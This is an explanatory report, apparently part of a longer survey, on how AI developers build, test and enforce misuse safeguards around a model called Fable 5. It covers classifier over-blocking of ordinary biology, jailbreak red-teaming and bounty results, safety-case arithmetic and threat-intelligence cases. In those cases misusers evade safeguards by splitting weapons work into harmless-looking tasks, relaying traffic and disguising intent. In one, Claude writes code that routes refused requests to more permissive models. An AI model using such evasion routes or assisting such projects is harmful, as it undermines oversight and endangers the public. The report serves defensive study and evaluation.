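Fable 5 is the best-documented case of a developer choosing to block too much and then narrowing the block. Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026, alongside Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted for a small group of approved users. Fable 5's new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged requests went to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Customers using the API got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback.

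Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but Fable 5 fell back on most requests about biology and chemistry. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it made the change because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with highly risky research, and because its models had become better at practical scientific work. For example, Mythos-class models had outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

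In the system card, the company concluded that Mythos 5 could not replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. In one exercise, six teams, each with a biologist and an AI specialist, used the model to plan a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Two of the three teams with a general microbiologist beat all three teams with a plant disease specialist. Six teams are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that the model could make up for missing expertise.

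Anthropic expected many false positives and accepted them so that people in other fields could use the model straight away. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic didn't keep the old narrow block because it considered misuse in biology potentially catastrophic.

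Fallbacks of all kinds occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, so the safeguards made little difference to most users, but that average does not show how they affected people who work in biology. A small outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gave the model 15 multiple-choice questions in each of eight academic subjects. The safeguards blocked 43 of the 120 questions, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

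| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

The classifier blocked school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes, at least as often as virology questions, so it was evidently responding to the subject rather than the danger. Fifteen questions per subject are too few to give precise rates, and the test shows only how the classifier behaved at one time.

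The fallback limited the disruption for people using the apps, who still got answers from a strong model. But *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some other users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task. Independent evaluators had to search logs to find out which model had answered, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, and those using the programming interface could get no answer at all. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

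Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, prepared new training examples, retrained the classifier and released it in early August. In the company's testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now mostly get through, and doctors can get more help with clinical work.

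Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no figure for how much it misses. The 85% therefore measures how much the change helped users, not whether it weakened the safeguard. The company has also kept a safety margin of requests that are very probably harmless but too close to dangerous ones for the classifier to separate reliably.

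The August update fixed the problem for students doing homework, but professional researchers such as virologists still faced much the same restrictions as in June. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, by then to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic continues to advise against using Fable models, including the current Fable 5.2, for professional biology or drug development. Researchers who want the full capabilities have to go through a verification programme.

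Part of that difference comes from how Anthropic counts errors. It defines a false positive as a flag on content that the classifier's rules don't cover. A toxicologist working on an antidote may be harmless, but the rules cover toxicology, so blocking the request counts as correct. A developer can also reduce its false positives by changing what it permits. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards blocked 60% fewer harmless requests than before, partly because the company had decided to let users search for software vulnerabilities, as Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* acknowledges.

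### Content and intent

Better training can teach a classifier to tell school biology from virology because the text differs, but it can't teach it to tell a vaccine developer from a weapon maker who asks the same question, or a technician from an intruder probing the same network. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors exploit such overlaps by presenting dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

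Some safeguards misjudge even the content of a request. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of AI models and the software that lets them act as agents. The models refused a significant share of routine research tasks and failed to recognise many concealed threats. Refusals tended to depend on the wording of a request rather than the underlying biology, so models could refuse harmless work over a flagged keyword and miss a hazard hidden in a protein structure file.

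This weakness is probably fixable. *BioTIER* (2026) compared 52 models and found that their refusal rates on dangerous biological questions differed by as much as 90 percentage points or more. It also found that a model can refuse more of those questions without refusing more questions about biology in general. The developers of the models that refused least could evidently do much better. But judging questions by how dangerous the answers would be still doesn't identify the person asking.

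More context helps identify harmful requests, but it is not always enough. For Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of users' requests and the model's answers, partly to find attacks spread over many requests that look harmless individually. In September 2026 the company reported that it had disrupted several cases of biological research that could have aided weapons development, but it could not determine whether the research was legitimate, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026). The people involved were scientists, and their requests did not necessarily show how they intended to use the results.

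## Testing whether safeguards hold

A classifier that recognises a dangerous request in plain words may miss the same request when someone disguises it. Error rates on ordinary traffic are therefore a poor measure of how well a safeguard will withstand a determined attacker, and testing that requires attacking the safeguard.

### What a developer has to show

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible. It aimed to make any that remained so slow and costly that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

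Attackers can also keep trying. In November 2026 the testing company Gray Swan ran a public contest in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break AI models. Attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against the most resistant of the 24 ranked models and 11.4% of the time against the least resistant, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. If attempts were independent, someone who made 1,000 of them against the most resistant model would have a 95% chance of at least one success. But one success may yield only one answer, while a serious attack usually needs many, and 1,000 attempts leave a long record in the developer's logs. Occasional failures are tolerable if attackers need a long time to find a reliable method or are noticed before they find one.

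Testers can measure how much effort it takes to break a model's safeguards. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that its experts needed 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the later one. The time rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. That is a big improvement, but an expert could still find such a jailbreak in a day's work.

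### Who does the testing

A red team attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses before anyone else does. Internal red teams know how the model and its classifiers work, so they can test each layer of defense separately and then together. The Frontier Model Forum warns that these teams may share their employer's blind spots. Outside firms bring experience from other companies' models. Developers often give testers more than a real attacker would have, such as higher usage limits, so that the tests are more likely to overestimate the risk than underestimate it.

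Bounty programmes pay outsiders for the jailbreaks they report, which brings in people a developer would never have thought to hire. However, a bounty that turns up nothing shows only that the people who entered found nothing they chose to report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, complain that OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks require a non-disclosure agreement with no time limit, and that the companies grade the findings themselves by criteria entrants can't see. Some capable people refuse to sign. (Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers.)

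Government institutes have no product to sell and can compare companies. AISI says its biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. Its main handicap is that a developer may give it only a short time to test before release.

Automated tests are easy to repeat after every change. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) ran a set of known attacks on a range of systems and found that unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Such a benchmark becomes less useful as developers learn to recognise its attacks, because a model may then refuse anything that looks like a known jailbreak but still be vulnerable to new ones. A model that refused everything would also get a perfect score. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) corrects for this by also measuring whether models answer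 harmless requests.

Anthropic published results from several of these tests when it launched Fable 5. Its bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, and the outside red teams had found none that worked on long agentic tasks. One outside partner sent the model harmful cybersecurity requests in single messages, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of the requests. But AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. AISI's progress probably deserves more weight than the bounty's failure to find a universal jailbreak, because it suggests that a skilled team with more time might have found one.

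A narrower jailbreak came to light within days of the launch and led to a US government order against the model. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The dispute also showed that developers and governments had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was.

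Anthropic has since drafted a scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks with its partners. It scores how much uplift a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that gets a model to find the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in December 2021, when the flaw became public, but would rate 0 today because every scanner detects it. In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a similar shared rating system, as Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

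### The FAR.AI comparison

Developers mostly compare a new model's safeguards with those of its predecessor, which doesn't help anyone compare companies. *AI Security Leaderboard*, by Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) for FAR.AI, applied the same tests to the leading models of four companies. The researchers assembled 1,000 candidate jailbreaks at random from known building blocks, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations. A candidate counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, the researchers first tried each candidate on eight requests per area, dropped those that failed on more than half, and tested the rest on larger sets.

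| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert-guided candidates | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The last two costs are lower bounds. A run of failures can't prove that no jailbreak exists, but it does limit how common they can be. If a share p of all possible candidates worked, the chance that 1,000 random ones would all fail is

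(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰,

which is about 5% when p is 0.3%. After 1,000 failures, then, one can be 95% confident that no more than about 3 candidates in 1,000 work, and an attacker picking at random would need at least 330 or so on average. Timm and colleagues combined a bound of this kind with the cost of testing each candidate. The true cost could be far higher, or there may be nothing to find.

The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's bounty result. If the testers were equally skilled and found jailbreaks at random, 1,000 hours without a success would imply an average of at least 330 hours per universal jailbreak. That is about eight weeks of full-time work for one person, but a thousand people could do it in 20 minutes each.

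The bound applies only to this search method. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which take more resources but can work especially well against the strongest safeguards. Less than a week after the leaderboard's launch, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that a universal jailbreak had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

The dollar figures are best read as a ranking because they assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, and other ways of calculating them change the amounts but not the order. The automated graders missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a human-checked sample, so the true counts are probably higher. But nobody tested whether the answers were accurate enough to help an attacker. In its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI says $58 was enough for an attack that drew harmful information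 from Grok 4.5 in every area, but according to the technical report, no universal jailbreak in biology was found for that model.

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the results. To meet it, a model must resist known and easily found jailbreaks in the five areas, using defences that other developers already run. A model that passes may still be insecure, since the standard leaves out whole classes of attack. A failure is more informative because it reveals a weakness that the developer could have fixed with published methods. Newer models don't always do better. Grok 4.5 no longer had Grok 4.3's weakness in biology, but it did about as badly or worse in the other four areas.

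Google and OpenAI have released newer models since July, and in November Gray Swan tested two of them for resistance to requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% with Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%. These are success rates for single attempts, not counts of reusable jailbreaks, so they don't show whether the gap FAR.AI found has narrowed.

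### From test results to expected harm

If a red team needs 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak, whether the safeguards are strong enough depends on who wants the model's help, how long they would persist, and what they could do with it. A safety case is meant to connect the test result to those facts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, follows a British military standard in defining a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. In the simplest kind, the developer argues that the model can't do anything dangerous enough to matter. Once it can, the developer has to argue that the safeguards are sufficient.

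Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through the second kind for a hypothetical developer worried about novices with less than $30,000 to spend. The steps are:

1. Specialists in the threat write a set of requests that represents the help a novice would need.
2. A red team tries to get useful answers past the safeguards and records how many it gets and how long they take. A separate test estimates how much time an attacker would lose to account bans.
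3. The developer estimates yearly harm without the model, with an unprotected model, and with the safeguards in place.
4. It releases the model only if the harm added by the protected version stays below a limit set in advance.
5. The red team keeps attacking after release. If the estimate is heading over the limit, the developer repairs the safeguards or restricts access within a month.

Expected yearly harm in the third step is

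R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time people are willing to invest, and p(t) is their chance of success after time t. Safeguards reduce p(t) by using up the attacker's time.

Suppose 100 people a year each spend ten weeks on a plot. Without the model 0.1% succeed, and with an unprotected model 2% do. If getting past the safeguards takes six of the ten weeks, each attacker has four weeks left for the plot. Four weeks with an unprotected model would give them a 0.3% chance of success. Expected successes per year are then 0.1 without the model, 2 with the unprotected model and 0.3 with the protected one. The protected model therefore adds 0.2 expected successes a year, and the developer multiplies that by D and compares the result with its limit.

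The speed of repair matters because a working jailbreak can spread overnight. Clymer and colleagues simulated safeguards failing suddenly and completely. With their example numbers, risk took three months to cross the limit, because people still needed time to carry out their plans. A developer that repaired the safeguards within one month would keep risk below the limit.

That delay is the weakest assumption in the argument. The model counts only plots that take at least two weeks, and Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't work where a few requests or a few days are enough to cause great harm. An intruder who needs a single software exploit may be finished before anyone notices the jailbreak. The other inputs, such as the number of attempts, are also guesses, and the researchers call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. A developer can choose pessimistic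 values for those inputs, but doing so won't slow down a fast attack.

Companies' published rules require less than this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists suitable evidence, including how much effort red teams need to get past safeguards, results from bounties and how often jailbreaks occur in use. Stelling and colleagues point out that the company doesn't commit to gathering any of this evidence, and leaves an internal advisory group to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient.

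### The weakest provider

Someone whom Fable 5 refuses can try Grok. If either model would do, the attack costs only as much as bypassing the weaker safeguards, which is $58 by FAR.AI's figures, however much Anthropic spends on its classifiers. Trying several models carries some risk, because each failed attempt gives a developer another chance to notice. Strong safeguards still limit misuse of abilities that only the best-guarded models have, but this protection disappears as models with weaker safeguards acquire the same abilities.

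The problem also affects the safety case, because a developer's model appears to add less harm if the baseline includes the help people can already get from a rival's poorly guarded model. Frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors have the same weakness.

A jailbreak that works on several models has to be fixed in each one, but current reporting rules make that difficult. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found it unclear whether people who sign a bounty's non-disclosure agreement may warn other affected developers. In August 2026 Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

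FAR.AI proposes that governments require its minimal standard when they buy AI systems, which would give the companies with the weakest safeguards a reason to improve. That could help with hosted models but would do much less for open-weight ones. In *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, AISI considers most kinds of safeguard largely infeasible once the weights are public. FAR.AI turned to open-weight models when proprietary ones kept refusing to rate how dangerous its test requests were.

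## Finding and stopping misuse after release

Jailbreaks that testers missed and harmful projects made up of innocent-looking requests may still leave traces in the developer's records. Developers employ investigators to search for these traces, work out who is behind them and warn others who can act, which is known in computer security as threat intelligence. Investigators can spend weeks on a case, while a classifier has only seconds to assess it.

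Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which is the large-scale copying of a model through its answers. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, so they show what misuse can look like but not how common it is.

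### From a first signal to a ban

In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity better, work that could help both vaccine developers and weapon makers. Reviewers opened an investigation because they were worried that the application presented the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military institute.

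Cases can also start with a tip. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, alerted Anthropic to a propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic. Investigators sometimes search without an alert. In one search, Anthropic's team reviewed 30 days of activity associated with the institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

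The next step is to read the account's history, because a single exchange may not reveal misuse. A Chinese app studio used Claude to pose as matches on more than 20 dating apps that promised real people. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 invented characters talked to at least 25,000 users, who paid to keep chatting. The studio's instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary role-play app. Anthropic says neither the payments nor the deception was visible in any single conversation.

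Investigators then look for other accounts run by the same people, using clues such as shared servers, payment details and near-identical prompts. One French advertising agency ran about 70 fake local news sites, and Anthropic used their shared hosting to trace them to a single account. A man in Bangladesh who mass-produced false political news had rotated through 29 accounts.

A link between accounts doesn't show that each one was used for harm. Of nine accounts that Anthropic tied to a Russian team building attack drones, eight had been used only for ordinary freelance work. Links can also point to the wrong person. An API key is a code that lets a program use a model at the key owner's expense. One hacker used keys stolen from Anthropic's customers to run a month-long campaign against European political organisations, and his tool mixed his requests with the owners' traffic. Banning the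 accounts behind those keys would have punished the victims of the theft.

In the grant case, the investigation led to a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The platform sent its traffic through US computers to get around the regional block. It also used a service with zero data retention, meaning the provider doesn't store what users send and receive.

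Investigators now have to judge intent and uplift. To judge uplift, Anthropic considers how much the model added to the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Intent is often harder to judge. It remained unclear in the biology cases, and Anthropic withheld the scientists' names and countries. In such cases a developer can instead enforce a rule whose violations are easier to prove, such as the rule against use from unsupported regions. This is practical, but people may then learn little about the danger from the official reason for a ban, and a scientist doing the same work in a supported country would not have broken the rule.

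Anthropic banned the accounts it had connected to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relay network, and notified government authorities and the other affected AI companies. In other cases it also published web addresses and account names so social media companies and network defenders could search for them. Anthropic also uses its findings to update its safeguards. After its weapons investigations, for example, it introduced classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development.

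The investigators then watch for the operators to return. The platform's operator returned within days and, within weeks, was developing the service through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The scientists kept accessing Claude through partner companies with zero data retention. The operator also changed the software to send more permissive models the biology requests that Claude would refuse, and added a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the operator presented it as a fix for excessive refusals.

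After the ban, the scientists also got some help from Claude with editing research documents that described the changes to the virus as a loss of function. An operator loses time and accounts to a ban like this. It can do more only if the other providers also act and there is some way to recognise the same people under new names.

Developers have some tools to keep banned users from returning. If an account shows signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, Anthropic can require the user to verify their identity, and it bans the account if they don't. When OpenAI banned accounts that ran scams from the Cambodian town of Poipet, it also blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Persistent groups come back anyway. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes new bans on a Russian influence operation that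 the company had exposed a year earlier.

### Requests that got through

A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in place of human software engineers on three missile programmes. They ran several copies of the model at once, with one writing guidance software, another doing research and a third checking the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of their requests. The group hid what the software was for and split the work over many sessions so that no single session showed the whole project.

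The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours members were asking Claude why. Anthropic's investigators found the group and banned its accounts, but by then its members had built a simulation toolkit that works offline without Claude.

The share of requests blocked is a poor guide to whether a project has been stopped, because a team that gets help with most of the parts can often fill in the rest. In an Iranian surveillance case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards did worse when the user broke the work into small web-development tasks. Blocks are still useful as clues. Few ordinary programmers repeatedly trigger a weapons filter, so an AI developer can send an account for review after repeated blocks.

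The toxin cases are harder to fix. Two researchers in state-supported programmes used Claude to catalogue and redesign toxins, which can be made into painkillers or poisons, and the biology classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic says this was by design. It built the classifier to stop novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but these researchers were experts working on new compounds with plausible medical uses.

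One of the two asked Claude to keep the identity of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague in the project's progress reports. That might make an investigator suspicious, but researchers also do this to protect unpublished work. Anthropic banned the accounts for evading its regional restrictions. A stricter classifier would have blocked other people's drug research as well as these projects, and Anthropic concludes that the most advanced biology abilities need trusted-user programmes.

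Blocking requests can limit the damage even when nobody has noticed the user. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu in mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. All of them went to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on stronger models blocked this kind of work. Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical. The company is assessing its own product, but its estimate fits what is known of those models' abilities.

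Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in the report involved Fable or the Mythos models. This is mildly encouraging, but Fable 5 was available for less than three of the nine months, and the report includes only misuse that the investigators found.

### What 832 banned accounts can show

Case studies can't show whether misuse is getting worse. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) tried to measure this using 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and recorded 13,873 observations.

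They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts: how threatening the actor is, how much the model contributed, and how much harm followed or could have followed. Because the parts are added, someone who built working malware but has no known victim still gets a score. Many risk formulas multiply such parts instead, so a zero in one makes the total zero. The scores rank what deserves attention, and a score of 60 doesn't mean twice the expected damage of a score of 30.

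Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks, and 560 of them used it to develop malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement (getting from one computer to others inside a network after breaking in), and their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The number of techniques an account used was a weak predictor of its risk. One espionage campaign used 30 techniques, about the same number as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used, but it scored the maximum of 100 because its operators had built software that let the model carry out successive stages of the attack with little human help. A detection system that only counts suspicious topics would underestimate the risk of such a campaign.

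The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. This could mean that attackers were getting more dangerous help from AI, but changes in who gets caught could also explain the rise.

Suppose there are 1,000 low-risk misusers and 1,000 higher-risk ones in both halves of the year. In the first half, investigators catch 20% of the low-risk group and 10% of the higher-risk group, so 100 of the 300 accounts they catch, or a third, are higher-risk. In the second half, they get better at spotting higher-risk misusers and catch 25% of them, while still catching 20% of the low-risk group. Now 250 of the 450 accounts they catch, or 56%, are higher-risk, even though nothing about the attackers has changed.

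Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. As evidence of a real change, they point to a shift in requests towards work inside networks that attackers had already entered. Attempts to list a victim's user accounts rose by 8.9%, for instance, while the development of malware and other tools fell by 12%. This makes a real change more likely, but the evidence comes from the same sample, and investigators would also find more work inside networks if they had become better at recognising it.

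The study includes only accounts that Anthropic noticed and banned, and that had enough detail for the researchers to match to the catalogue. This probably favours busy and careless users over those who work slowly, use stolen keys or spread a project over many accounts. It also excludes people who attack with other companies' models, or with open-weight models on their own computers. Guru and colleagues also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing, which may well be true, but percentages within a selected group can't show it.

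The sample is more reliable as a record of methods. Anthropic has used it to extend its classifiers and activation probes to the techniques associated with high scores, and has started work on signals for detecting attacks that a model runs by itself.

### Several models and ordinary tools

OpenAI's threat reports, published since early 2024, show that one developer may see little of an operation. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, published in February 2026, found that attackers typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different AI models at different stages. One of the accounts OpenAI banned was connected to a person in Chinese law enforcement, whose activity revealed a large, well-funded covert influence programme.

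The dating apps worked in much the same way. Claude held the conversations, a small model from another company suggested replies to human workers, and an image model made the profile pictures. The workers took live video calls, which helped convince users the apps were genuine. The company behind the image model might have seen only requests for attractive faces. Anthropic told the other providers what it knew, so they could reassess those requests with that context.

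A clue found by one developer can also lead to a much larger operation. An OpenAI investigation reported in August 2026 started from some AI-generated social media posts and uncovered a network built around a website of copied academic work and an index favorable to Russia. The network seems to have reached few people. Anthropic often sees influence operations while operators are still preparing them, but loses sight of them once the content is published. Social media companies usually see them only after publication, so each side needs the other's information.

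If AI does only part of the work in an operation, banning the AI accounts may leave most of the operation intact. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes a Russian campaign that used a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published was original research by local staff who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The Russians used ChatGPT for other tasks, including creating fake leaked documents. They could replace ChatGPT for those tasks, and the staff didn't need it for their research.

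Refusals are similarly limited when people can do the task without AI. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a China-linked group that asked for short insults aimed at a well-known dissident. The models refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him, but the group could write insults without help.

### Stored records and privacy

To recognise a project that someone has split into harmless-looking pieces, a developer has to keep the pieces long enough to compare them. Take an invented case in which one account in 10,000 belongs to a weapons engineer, and each flight-control question is twice as likely to come from such an account as from an ordinary one. If the questions are independent, the odds that an account belongs to a weapons engineer after n of them are

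odds = 2ⁿ / 9,999.

After one question the odds are about 1 in 5,000, far too low to justify any action. After 14 they are about 1.6 to 1, a probability of 62%. A system that discards each exchange after checking it evaluates every question as if it were the first. If the engineer spreads the 14 questions evenly over seven accounts, the odds for each account reach only about 1 in 2,500, so investigators also need records that let them connect accounts. The calculation treats the questions as independent, but real questions are not, because a model-aircraft hobbyist also asks many of them.

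Anthropic introduced a 30-day storage rule with Fable 5 and applies it to conversations with its strongest models. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the rule by citing espionage and extortion campaigns, as well as an attack in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a request in the hope that one will work. The company already stored consumers' conversations, so the rule mainly affected organisations that had negotiated zero data retention. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in cases such as an automated flag, and each time they do, it is recorded in a log that they can't alter. The company deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

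Customers objected almost at once. By the day after Fable 5's release, Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of the model, according to Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Microsoft worried that if Anthropic's systems flagged a conversation, investigators at a rival company might see its customer data and corporate information, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*. Banks, law firms and drug companies had a further problem because legal and regulatory duties restrict who may see some of their records, and a promise that few people will look doesn't satisfy a rule that bars all outsiders.

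In September, Anthropic partly relaxed its data retention requirement after pushback from enterprises, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the replacement system, which the company designed with more than 100 organisations. Customers keep the records in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Automated systems run by Anthropic or the cloud provider analyse a rolling window of traffic and send any warnings to the customer's security team. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the system entered public beta in November. The warnings contain neither prompts nor answers. Until the system is ready for them, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data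 retention. For everyone else, the default remains 30 days of retention, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

This arrangement suits a bank that is worried about a stolen key or a dishonest employee, since the bank wants to catch the culprit and knows its own staff. It is much less useful when the customer is the one misusing the model. The platform that served the virologists had used zero data retention to hide their questions, and a warning to its operator would only have prompted him to be more careful. Anthropic has some protection against such customers because it decides which organisations are eligible, keeps its live classifiers running on all traffic, and can withdraw the arrangement after misuse.

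In August, OpenAI was testing Private Safety Processing with early customers. The system sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without the text behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's investigators would learn that a customer looks suspicious, but would have to judge the case without reading what the customer wrote. Because the classifiers described earlier often flag harmless people, the signal alone is a weak basis for a ban. It could be enough to start a conversation with the customer or ask for permission to see more.

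Keeping records for thirty days is also a compromise. That is long enough to catch a burst of jailbreak attempts and most of a fast-moving campaign. But a patient group that works on one part of a project every few weeks could stay below the threshold in every thirty-day window, unless an early flag leads the developer to keep the records longer. A longer period would catch more of these groups but would also mean storing more of everyone else's conversations.

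### Undetected misuse and prevented harm

Nobody knows how much misuse investigators fail to find. The number of bans doesn't help, since better detection raises it too. Developers could get a rough estimate by comparing two separate ways of finding operations. If classifiers find n₁ of them, outside tips find n₂, and m appear on both lists, the total is roughly

N = n₁n₂ / m.

If classifiers found 60 operations and tips found 20, including 5 that classifiers also found, the estimated total would be 240. The two methods together would have found 75, leaving about 165 undetected. Ecologists use a similar method to count fish. The formula assumes that the two methods work independently, but operators who hide well from classifiers probably hide well from outside researchers too. The true total would therefore tend to be higher. Developers could also have investigators read a random sample of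 accounts that nothing has flagged, but that means reading the conversations of people who have given no cause for suspicion.

The harm that bans prevent is just as uncertain, because it depends on what the operators would have done without the ban and what they do after it. Microsoft could count phishing messages before and after the Tycoon2FA takedown, but most AI cases offer nothing comparable to count. Many of the influence operations in Anthropic's report had almost no genuine readers when the company banned them. Anthropic may have caught them early, or they might have failed anyway.

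A ban can also come after the model has done most of the work. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards and, as the consultant requested, can compile a dossier on any phone number without requiring a warrant. Anthropic banned the account, but this did not shut down the platform, which runs on the service's own computers with a locally installed model.

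## Who does this work and who decides

Separate teams usually write a developer's usage rules, build its classifiers and investigate its banned accounts. Misuse can get through if one team does its job badly, or if its good work never reaches the people who need it. The person who decides whether a model is ready for release usually works for the company that will profit from it.

### The teams inside a developer

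Companies divide the work differently, and a small developer may give several of these jobs to one person.

| Job | What the team does | What it hands on | How the handover can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Decides which uses to forbid, including disputed ones | Written rules | The rules name a subject instead of a danger, and the classifier blocks harmless specialists |
| Threat modelling and testing | Works out who would need the model's help, and measures how much it gives | A list of abilities to guard | The results arrive too close to the launch for anyone to act on them |
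| Safeguard engineering | Trains refusals and builds classifiers | Flagged exchanges | The classifiers produce more flags than reviewers can read |
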